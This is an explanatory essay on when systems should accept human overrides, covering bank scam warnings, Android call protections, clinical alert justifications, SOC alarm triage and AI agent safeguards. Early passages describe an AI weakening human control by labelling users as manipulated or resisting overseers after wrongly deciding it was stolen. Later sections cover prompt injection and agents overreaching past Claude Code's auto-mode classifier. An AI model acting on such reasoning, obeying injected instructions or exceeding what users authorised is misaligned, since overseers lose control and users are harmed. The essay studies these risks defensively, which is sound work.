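The likelihood ratio can't correct the system's own errors about manipulation, because the system estimates the ratio itself. If the system greatly overestimates how often attackers manipulate its users, it will set the ratio close to 1, and users' objections will barely change its estimate of danger. It may even treat persistent objections as a sign that an attacker has coached the user.

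Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI could have a reason to weaken human control without wanting to hurt anyone. If it treats its goal as settled and gives no weight to the chance that an override would correct a mistake, then any possibility of an override lowers its expected success. Even an AI that aims at human welfare could gain by making overrides less likely, because it can do so without harming people, for example by classifying users as manipulated. The argument does not apply to an AI that is uncertain about its goal, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common it is for AIs to treat their goals as settled.

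Attackers can exploit the same freedom by making a legitimate user look manipulated. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, someone may deceive a model to trigger a harmful intervention, and this may be hard to detect within one conversation. Anthropic therefore prefers that the model raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

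The document still leaves room for the excuse. If someone has stolen the model, or a group inside Anthropic is bypassing the company's official decision-making, the model no longer has to support their efforts to control it. That exception is hard to avoid, since without it the model would have to obey whoever stole it. But a model that wrongly concluded it had been stolen could resist its real overseers.

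### Should a system always obey a request to stop?

The overrides discussed so far are towards risk, meaning that a person allows something the system flagged. A person can also override towards caution, by stopping or limiting something the system would have done. One answer to the safety objection is that a system should always honour overrides towards caution and weigh only those towards risk. It could then never use suspected manipulation as a reason to keep running.

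Anthropic similarly tells its models to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions that ask for more restraint. For example, if a message of doubtful origin tells the model not to swear, the model can comply, because it would accept that request from any user. Anthropic also wants the model to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, even if the model disagrees, because stopping is rarely harmful.

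The cost threshold already produces much of this asymmetry. If wrongly stopping costs £50 and wrongly continuing costs £1,000, a system should ignore a request to stop only if it still puts the chance of harm below 4.8% after taking the request into account. A fixed rule goes further because it does not depend on that estimate, which may be wrong.

But stopping can also be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Anthropic compares its model to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand instead of abandoning it halfway through. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them.

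Designers can deal with many of these cases by preparing a safe way to stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises three conditions that Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023. A system should shut down when asked, keep the human informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help, and ensure that shutting down does no harm. A car could meet the third condition by pulling over before it switches off, so that obeying a mistaken or malicious request would cause a delay instead of a crash.

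An override's direction also depends on its effect, whatever its wording. "Turn off the virus scanner" is a request to stop a program, but doing so exposes the phone to attack, so scammers who tell people to disable their phones' protection are asking for an override towards risk.

A harder problem is who decides whether an override is towards risk. Suppose engineers want to loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, or retrain a model that has learned the wrong values. The model may rate either change as dangerous. If it can refuse changes it classifies as overrides towards risk, it again has an excuse to disobey.

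Designers should decide in advance which overrides the system must always accept and which it may weigh. Authorised people could always pause, shut down or retrain the system, while the system could weigh overrides for a listed set of actions, such as making payments, deleting data or disabling protection. An attacker who deceived an authorised engineer could still do serious damage, so the powers to pause, shut down or retrain need safeguards outside the system, such as approval from a second engineer.

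If the system judges that the user is being manipulated, it should at most hold or decline the listed actions, and a person should be able to review that judgement. A bank that wrongly holds a customer's payment has inconvenienced her, and she can complain. If its software moved her savings to a "safe account" after detecting a suspected scam, it would be making the same kind of transfer that scammers trick customers into making.

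## Which signals separate an informed override from an induced one?

A second check helps a bank only if coached victims fail it more often than honest customers do, so answers a scammer can supply help little. It is safer to judge an override by evidence that did not come from the suspected manipulator. Four kinds of signal can provide such evidence, and some are much harder to fake than others.

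| Signal | What the system checks | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Calls, screen sharing, remote-control software, haste, a new payee, unusual behaviour | Give up live contact with the victim, or build up a normal-looking history first |
| Source | Whether the request began with the user or with a message, web page or caller | Persuade the user to make the request in their own name |
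| Scope | Whether the user's approval covers this action | Exploit a vague approval |
| Corroboration | Whether an independent record supports the story | Tamper with someone else's records |

### Calls, screen sharing and other circumstances

Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a scam warning that appears when someone opens a participating bank's app while sharing their phone's screen and talking to a number that is not in their contacts. The warning includes a button that ends the call and stops the screen sharing, and the user must wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google first tried this in Britain in 2025, extended it to most major banks there, and began an American pilot that December.

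Android also blocks some changes completely during calls with people outside the user's contacts. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) lists turning off the phone's malware scanner, installing an app from outside the official store for the first time, and granting accessibility permissions, which can let a malicious app control the phone. In December 2026, Google added developer options, a settings menu for programmers, to the blocked changes, according to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026).

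The phone detects the call and the screen sharing directly, so a coached victim cannot hide them. The scammer could avoid the warning by not using screen sharing, but then he couldn't see what the victim is doing. He could also ask the victim to bank on a computer, where the phone's warning would not appear.

Requiring several circumstances at once makes a warning much more precise. Suppose customers open a banking app a million times, and a scammer is coaching them during 100 of them. In this example, 70% of victims and 2% of honest customers are on a call with an unsaved number, and 40% of victims and 0.01% of honest customers are on such a call and also sharing their screen.

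| Warning appears during | Victims warned | Honest customers warned | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any call with an unsaved number | 70 | 19,998 | 0.35% |
| Such a call with screen sharing | 40 | 100 | 29% |

The narrower rule misses 30 more victims but spares almost 20,000 honest customers.

Google's announcement does not give the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Google says the British pilot helped "thousands" of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money, but not how many people saw the warning, how many of them were talking to a scammer, or how many victims waited 30 seconds and carried on. Another Android feature, which looks for callers impersonating the user's contacts, has flagged more than a million suspected fakes since June 2026, but Sharma reports no error rate for that feature either.

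Other signals are weaker evidence. Fraudsters often use remote-control software, but so do genuine technicians. Someone who hires a builder is likely to be paying a new payee, and investment scammers can become established payees by starting with small payments. A quick override may come from habit rather than coaching, and a scammer who learns that banks measure speed can tell the victim to slow down.

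Circumstances are also a weak signal of manipulation when an attacker has falsified the facts but isn't guiding the victim. Mr and Mrs D paid a fake invoice sent from their builder's hacked email account, and the attacker didn't need to coach them. A system that looked only for calls and screen sharing would have treated their payment as safe.

### Why a fingerprint does not help

A bank may respond to a suspicious payment by asking for a password, code or fingerprint, which is useful against a thief. For example, Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a fingerprint or face check that keeps a thief who knows the PIN out of a phone its owner has marked as lost.

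A coached victim is the real account holder, so she passes a fingerprint check as easily as an uncoached customer does, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. The bank makes things worse if it treats the fingerprint as proof that she understood the payment.

Hiding the password from the scammer also doesn't stop the victim from logging in and sending the money herself. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Android blanks out login fields and payment screens during screen sharing, and that in October 2026 Google began extending this from apps to web pages in Chrome. This keeps the scammer from reading the password or watching the payment.

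### Who started the request

An override deserves more suspicion if the idea came from someone who contacted the user. Someone coaching the user could dictate their answer about where the idea came from, so the system needs a way to find out without asking them.

Google's verified financial calls, announced in May 2026 with the banks Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, are a good example. When a call appears to come from the user's bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling, and hangs up if it isn't. A bank can also list numbers it never uses for outgoing calls, and Android ends any call that appears to come from one of them.

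A caller cannot change the bank's record of its own calls by persuading the customer. But a check against that record covers only calls that seem to come from a participating bank whose app the customer has installed and signed in to, so it does not catch a scammer who claims to be a police officer.

AI agents have a similar problem. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may follow them as though they came from the user. One defence is to label every piece of data with whether it came from a trusted source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works.

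1. The user's own request starts out as trusted, and material that an outsider could have written starts out as untrusted.
2. Anything the agent derives from both kinds of data counts as untrusted.
3. The software hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner can pass the text to a tool, or to a separate model that works in isolation, without reading it.
4. If the planner decides to read the text, everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data.
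5. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels. If untrusted data could not have influenced the decision, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user.

A second rule lets the agent send data out without asking if every recipient is allowed to read it, since even a successful attacker could not use that action to leak the data. The labels also record who may read each item, and data derived from two documents may go only to people who were allowed to read both.

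The user can also approve a source instead of each action. Suppose a colleague emails a to-do list with ten tasks. If the agent only reads the email, it needs permission ten times. If the user first confirms that the email is trustworthy, the agent can complete all ten tasks after one question. This reduces alert fatigue but makes a mistake more harmful, because an attacker who has added an eleventh task needs to get past only one question.

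Kolluri and colleagues tested their agent, Prudentia, on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An ordinary agent that asked about every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without any approval. An agent with basic labels completed 35.5%, and Prudentia, which plans its work to avoid unnecessary questions, completed 59.1%. In a separate test on simulated websites, hidden instructions diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which completed its tasks there without asking for approval.

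The researchers counted the questions an agent would have to ask but did not put them to people. They assumed users would approve the harmless actions and stop the malicious ones. Fewer questions should help users pay attention, but someone like Mr D might well vouch for an email from his builder's real address.

The labels also assume that the user is trustworthy. If a web page persuades the user to type in a harmful "fix", as in the ClickFix scams, the instruction is labeled as trusted because it came from the user. Labels can therefore show an attacker's influence on the agent but not on the user.

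As of April 2026, none of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined offered labels of this kind. They attribute this more to the concept than to the effort involved, since most users don't think about where each piece of data came from or what it has touched. A product could spare users most of this thinking by assigning the labels itself and asking only a plain question, such as "Do you trust this email?"

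### Whether the approval covers the action

A person may have genuinely approved something narrower than what the system is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, tries to detect such mismatches. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

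Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process.

1. Reading, searching and other steps that change nothing go ahead without review. So do actions covered by narrow permissions the user has already set, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
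3. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is another AI model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's explanations and the contents of whatever it has read.
4. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it examines the same evidence again and reasons step by step. It checks whether the action is on a list of dangerous kinds, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised it.
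5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The classifier treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent finds a job with a similar name and tries to delete it, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user never identified that job and it may belong to someone else. The classifier also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission.

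Here the suspected manipulator is the agent, or whoever wrote the material it has read. The agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or a web page might contain instructions to allow it. The classifier receives neither the agent's messages nor the material it has read, so they can't persuade it directly. When Anthropic tried including them, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. It missed the fewest when the user's messages were also withheld, but then it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

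Without this material, if the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
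| Full process | 0.4% | 17% |

On these figures, the classifier blocks overreaching actions about 200 times as often as ordinary ones, so a block is strong evidence that something is wrong. The miss rate, measured on only 52 examples, is much less certain than the rate of false blocks and could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the agent overwrote the code's shared history, and the classifier counted the request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

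Vague approvals caused far more trouble in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Agents often used such edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a command.

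The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so a block was no evidence of danger. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But together the two tests suggest that auto mode is good at catching actions the user plainly did not request and poor at deciding how far a loose request extends. Users can reduce the problem by naming the target, such as asking the agent to delete three particular branches instead of to "clean up".

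A misled user can still make a clear request. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every action the researchers tried when they put the instruction in the user's own message. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even when the user asks.

### Records the attacker did not write

Independent records can sometimes expose a false story that the user sincerely believes. If Mr and Mrs D's bank had compared the new account details with those on the builder's earlier invoice, it would have found a mismatch. Honest builders also change banks, so the next step would be to ring the builder on a number obtained before the request.

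A record is useful only if the attacker could not have supplied it. Ms T, who lost her deposit to a fake landlord, had a copy of the landlord's passport, but if the impostor supplied it, it did not confirm who she was dealing with. The attackers who infected the 3CX app also got a valid signature for it, so the signature did not show that the app was safe. A document is much harder to fake if it predates the request and someone other than the requester has kept it.

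A missing record is weaker evidence of an attack than a matching record is of legitimate activity. In a SOC, the natural record is a change ticket, which engineers file before they alter a system. Suppose 60% of legitimate changes have a ticket and 2% of attacks appear to have one, perhaps because they coincide with planned work. Finding a ticket then divides the odds of an attack by 30, while finding none multiplies them by only about 2.5. Harmless activity can easily lack a record, as the supercomputing centre's undocumented scanner did.

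For AI agents, the system can check the facts itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings. The classifier can now check whether code is about to go to a public or private site, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects the agent to attempt unprompted, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use.

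The system can also run a command to check its effects. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file it refers to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no internet access. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send. A separate AI model then compares this record with the user's task and either keeps the changes or undoes them.

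The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file. Each task was paired with a harmless one that used the same request and command but a safe version of the tool. They varied the evidence the approving model received.

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
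| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading more of the conversation prevented some harm, but it also made the model block more of the harmless commands. Predicting the commands' effects had the same drawback. Observing the effects let the model tell harmful commands from harmless ones, and it did best without the conversation. That last result may not carry over to other work, because the hidden action here was always one that nobody had requested. Elsewhere, the model would need to know the task to judge whether deleting a file was a mistake.

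In Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, keeping the same model for approvals, the figure fell to 6.9%. They had designed these tasks to hide the danger from anyone reading the command. On a more varied set of tasks, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

No attacker in these tests tried to deceive Caper. A malicious program could run harmlessly until it detects that it has left the isolated copy, or it could wait before doing harm, as the malware in the 3CX app did.

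### What the signals cost honest users

People who aren't being scammed also take calls, use remote support and act in haste. In the banking example, they made up 100 of the 140 people who saw the narrower warning. Making each of them wait 30 seconds would take 50 minutes in total, which would be worthwhile if it stopped even a few of the 40 scams. Warning everyone on a call with an unsaved number would take about 167 hours, and customers would soon learn that the warning was nearly always wrong.

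Android's protections don't apply to calls with saved contacts, so people can still help their grandparents over the phone, as Android Authority points out. But a genuine helpline is often an unsaved number. A disabled customer who calls one for help with accessibility settings may have to hang up before changing them, and so lose the guidance they need. Signals based on past behaviour also burden people whose lives have just changed, such as someone who has moved to a new country and may have only new payees.

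Detecting these signals also requires surveillance, though some need much less than others. The screen-sharing warning appears to depend only on the circumstances, so Google doesn't need to listen to the call, according to Android Authority. Kleidermacher says the blocks on changing settings during calls work entirely on the phone. By contrast, an optional protection for Google Messages sends the context of conversations with unknown senders to AI models in the cloud. Google says nobody, including Google, can read the data there, Pogorelec reports.

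To look for breaks with past behaviour, a bank has to keep a behavioural history of every customer, including the great majority whom nobody ever tries to defraud. Call data from mobile networks can be less intrusive if the bank requests it only after flagging a payment and the network discloses only whether the customer is on a call.

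## Does asking for a justification help?

Many systems let a person override a flag only after giving a reason. For example, a doctor types why the patient needs the drug, or a bank customer says what the payment is for. Asking for a reason could make the person think again, give the system evidence about the override, or make whoever decided accountable for the decision. It can do one of these well without achieving the others.

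### Whether writing a reason changes the decision

The best-known trial is *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016). It involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles who treated respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one or several of three measures for 18 months. One suggested alternative treatments. Another sent clinicians a monthly email comparing their prescribing with their peers'. The third, "accountable justification", required anyone prescribing an antibiotic to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record showed that they had given no justification.

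Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits with the justification prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the prompt accounted for an extra fall of about 7 percentage points. The comparison emails produced an extra fall of about 5 points, and the suggested alternatives had no clear effect.

Much of the benefit disappeared after the prompts stopped. Hedt and Gersema report in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had previously had to justify it. It fell from 14% to 12% in the control clinics, so the gap shrank from about 8 points to about 2. Clinicians who had received the comparison emails kept more of their improvement, and their rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%.

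The trial doesn't show whether the clinicians thought harder, didn't want a colleague to read a weak excuse, or just wanted to avoid the typing. The reason hardly matters for antibiotics that do nothing for a cold, but it matters a great deal for flags that are usually wrong, because embarrassment and extra typing also deter people with good reasons to override. Nearly every override in the trial was a mistake, so the trial can't show whether a prompt deters bad overrides more than good ones.

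Other trials of justification prompts have had mixed results. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, studied 22,616 patients with acute pain who had not received an opioid for a year. All the clinicians saw a guideline when they tried to prescribe an opioid, and some also had to type a justification. The odds of a prescription were 26% lower with the justification, but the margin of error ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. Clinicians prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of the patients, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so there were few prescriptions to prevent. The health systems had also asked the researchers not to mark missing justifications in the record, so the prompt put less pressure on clinicians than the antibiotic prompt did.

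*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot trial, also found that asking for a justification had no significant effect on inappropriate prescribing. The overall rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% after every participant completed a training module, so the justification prompt again had little room to lower it further.

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) found clearer results in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*. They tested pop-up alerts with 371 clinicians at 60 practices in and around Chicago. The alerts discouraged prostate cancer tests in men aged 76 or over, urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over, and overly aggressive diabetes treatment in patients aged 75 or over. After 18 months, the annual rates had fallen by 8.7, 5.5 and 1.4 per 100 patients respectively, relative to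 clinicians who received only training.

Only the prostate and urine alerts required a justification, and they had the larger effects. But those alerts concerned tests, and skipping a test is easier than changing a treatment that a patient already takes. All the alerts also described possible harms or what good practice looked like, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the justification.

Asking for reasons may improve record-keeping without changing decisions, which could also explain the urine result. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnosis code that would explain it, so a clinician who started recording symptoms more carefully would seem to have improved even without ordering fewer tests. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate unnecessary testing from poor record-keeping.

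In the year after these alerts ended, prostate testing rose again but the reduction in urine testing lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). The researchers recommend keeping such alerts or showing them less often to limit alert fatigue.

Nobody in these trials was overruling a machine-learning system. The trial protocol *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* comes closer. Its justification prompts appear only when a patient is at elevated risk of an overdose and a clinician takes a risky step, such as starting an opioid or prescribing a high dose.

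### Good decisions with bad explanations

A system could accept well-explained overrides and question the rest if a good reason indicated a good override. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well reasons and decisions match. Twelve full-time analysts at a working European SOC received six cases from its records, containing 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. They had their usual tools and 30 minutes. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was real and explained why in their own words. Three researchers then compared each explanation with the actual cause.

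| Cause of the alarm | Real threat? | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal security scanner | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allowed | No | 11 | 1 |
| Attempt to contact a server that controls malware | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connection checks | No | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on an employee's computer | Yes | 10 | 4 |

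The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%). They wrote an explanation for 57 of those decisions, and the researchers judged that only 22 of the explanations (39%) gave the true cause. The paper's results for individual cases add up to 23 rather than 22.

In the developer case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one gave a valid explanation, "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu". This was not exactly false, but this SOC treats such downloads as suspicious, so it was a reason to investigate further. Some participants confirmed that they had decided because the activity felt normal. In other cases, analysts just copied the alarm's name or the software's output.

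Experience and confidence did not predict who explained well. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while another with a low opinion of their own ability gave several good ones. Moosmann and colleagues think the analysts relied largely on intuition, but they accept that some may have known the true cause and expressed it badly. Most analysts also said they had too little time.

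The analysts correctly dismissed false alarms 41 times and wrongly dismissed real ones four times. None of the four mistakes had a valid explanation, but neither did 27 of the 41 correct dismissals. A SOC that rechecked every dismissal without a valid explanation would have had to review 31 dismissals to catch the four mistakes.

That might be worthwhile when a third of the cases are real threats, as they were here. If only 1 alarm in 1,000 were real and the analysts performed equally well, the SOC would have to recheck about 3,400 correct dismissals for each mistake it caught. The comparison also slightly favours explanations because the researchers never accepted an explanation for a wrong decision, although they read those explanations and found none valid.

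Twelve analysts and six hand-picked cases are too few to give precise rates for other SOCs. The analysts also had to work alone, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. The Windows case is doubtful because the alarm is treated as false in the paper's main text but labeled true in a footnote. Even without that case, only 12 of the 32 correct dismissals had a valid explanation, so a weak explanation is a poor reason to reject an override.

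### What doctors write when they override

Override reasons in hospitals are often even less informative. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two Saudi hospitals where staff overrode 4.2 million medication alerts, 95.2% of the total, between June 2015 and December 2017. Staff selected a reason from a menu that included an option for giving no reason, which they chose for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which records who made the decision but not why.

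Staff typed their own reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". But when two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides, they judged 79% appropriate. That is not the rate for the hospitals as a whole, because the pharmacists sampled similar numbers from most types of alert, while warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts. Still, the review shows that many overrides can be acceptable even when staff record almost no usable reasons for them.

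Doctors in an American study gave reasons that looked more sensible. Samal, Chen and colleagues (*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, 2025) studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or choose a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

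Such reasons are promises that no system can verify when the doctor makes them. Samal and colleagues take them as a sign that doctors had read the recommendation and had sound clinical grounds for waiting, which is plausible because one high reading can mislead. But a doctor who only wanted to close the window could choose the same reason just as quickly, and "will review chart" applies to almost any doctor who has just opened a chart.

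When a doctor justifies an override by promising to monitor the patient, the patient's record can later show whether they did. In their Boston study of drug interactions, Slight and colleagues found 121 overrides they judged appropriate in which the prescriber had promised to "monitor as recommended", but the charts showed monitoring in only 43 (36%). A hospital that accepts "will monitor" as a justification should therefore check that the monitoring happened.

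Even accepting the alert was a poor guide to what the doctor did next. Doctors who placed the recommended blood test order through the kidney alert signed it only 32.5% of the time. But the alert still seems to have influenced them. Doctors who saw it took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, often outside the alert, compared with 34.6% among doctors who did not see it.

Doctors could also postpone the alert until the next visit without giving a reason, and they did so 182 times. Samal and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have lacked time or may have wanted to avoid giving a reason. Some people will probably avoid explaining an override if the system gives them another way past the flag.

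The most useful reasons were among the 98 comments that doctors typed themselves. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had previously caused the patient a dangerous swelling. Another wrote that the patient did not have kidney disease. A hospital can check both claims and correct its records or its alert. Other doctors typed "x" or complained that the alert was stopping them from starting the visit.

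### Reasons that a record can confirm

A hospital often doesn't need to ask whether a patient has taken a drug before, because it keeps records of the drugs it gives. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* compares 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023 with the hospital's records.

Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts. Their most common reason, at 42.8%, was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. The second most common, at 29.1%, was that they had reviewed the chart and no action was required. None of the nine most common reasons was that the patient had tolerated the drug. Some doctors told the researchers informally that they expected false alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

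The hospital's records were much more informative. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of these alerts and 98.8% of the others, so an override was almost no help in telling whether the patient had received the drug before. The records showed an earlier dose for about 70,600 of the overrides and no earlier dose for about 29,800.

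An earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, and it may have caused the allergy. A dose given after someone recorded the allergy is better evidence, and the hospital had a record of one for 52% of all alerts. But the patient may have reacted to that dose too. The dose may also have resulted from an earlier habitual override, in which case one careless decision would help justify the next. The software should therefore check for both the dose and any signs of a reaction after it.

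The researchers estimate that prior tolerance could make it safe to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts, though they call for more work on how to do this without harming patients. Suppressing 52% would leave about 48,700 alerts a year at this hospital instead of 101,492. Doctors would answer fewer questions, and a larger share of them would concern something the hospital did not already know.

### When the attacker has supplied the answer

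A doctor who types "CCCC" as a justification is probably trying to save time, while a scam victim may answer a bank's questions carefully and in detail because someone has told her what to say.

A polished answer can therefore mislead a bank in the opposite direction from a clumsy one. Suppose 10% of the payments a bank questions are scams, 90% of the victims give a fluent, detailed answer, and only 70% of honest customers do. Using the likelihood ratio, the odds of a scam after a fluent answer are

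1/9 × 0.9/0.7 = 1/7

which is a 12.5% chance. After a hesitant answer, the chance falls to about 3.6%. A bank that released payments for fluent customers and held them for hesitant ones would be getting it backwards.

These percentages are invented. A bank should give little weight to whether an answer sounds fluent or hesitant, because a customer who has spent months planning an extension will also answer fluently, and scammers could easily tell victims to hesitate.

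A false answer can also lead the bank to show the wrong warning. Some banks ask customers to choose the purpose of a payment and then warn them about scams involving that kind of payment. If a scammer has told a customer to choose "building work", she will see advice about rogue builders instead of the more useful warning that no real bank asks its customers to help catch a thief.

Getting customers to tell the truth would not solve the problem either. Ms T, who lost her rental deposit, answered her bank honestly but was wrong about who the landlord was, so even a perfect method of detecting lies would not have caught her mistake.

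Companies face similar problems with data-loss-prevention tools, which try to stop confidential information from leaving the organisation. Microsoft's Purview, for example, can block an employee from sharing a sensitive file but let them continue if they give a business reason. Employees can choose from prepared reasons, such as a manager's approval.

An employee in a hurry can give a manager's approval as the reason for an override without having asked anyone. An employee can also give that reason sincerely after someone impersonating the finance director requests the payroll file. The reason becomes useful if the software contacts the manager through the company's own directory before releasing the file. If the software only records the reason, the company can later see what the employee believed, but this doesn't stop the attacker from getting the file.

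### Whether forced reasons mainly shift blame

If a system records a reason but lets the action go ahead, its main effect may be to shift blame from the organisation to the person who clicked. The Saudi hospitals' records give this objection some indirect support. The most common reason recorded there was the physician's approval, which helps to establish who was responsible but doesn't explain the decision. However, staff may have chosen that option only because it was convenient.

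Ms T's bank asked her questions and gave her warnings, which did not prevent the fraud, but the ombudsman concluded that the bank could not reasonably have done more. The questions were worth asking because another customer might have realised that something was wrong. But a bank can benefit from having asked a question even if the answer was never likely to reveal a scam.

Responsibility can also improve decisions. The antibiotic prompt was designed to use clinicians' concern for their reputation, and it reduced inappropriate prescribing. This can work on a doctor who suspects an antibiotic is unnecessary and can choose not to prescribe it, but it is unlikely to work on a deceived customer who already thinks she is doing the right thing. Recording her answer may only make it easier to blame her later.

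An organisation rarely needs to ask who approved an action, because the person has usually logged in. It can record the name automatically and ask only for facts it can use. People who are less worried about defending themselves may also give more candid answers, though none of these studies tested that.

### Questions worth asking

In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts explained the scanner alarm better than the other alarms because one entry in the security operations center's database identified the machine. Asking for a justification is most useful when the answer is that specific and the system can check it.

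| Setting | Vague question | Specific question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Why are you overriding this alert? | When did the patient last tolerate this drug? | Drug records and notes made after the dose |
| SOC | Why is this alarm false? | Which machine or rule caused it? | List of machines and firewall rules |
| Bank | What is this payment for? | Which earlier payment or invoice does it relate to? | Payment history, or a call to the payee on an older number |
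| Company files | What is the business reason? | Who approved this transfer? | A message to that person through the company directory |

The system should first look up what it can, and ask for a justification only when the answer could change what it does. An answer it can't check should barely change its estimate of danger, however well written the answer is.

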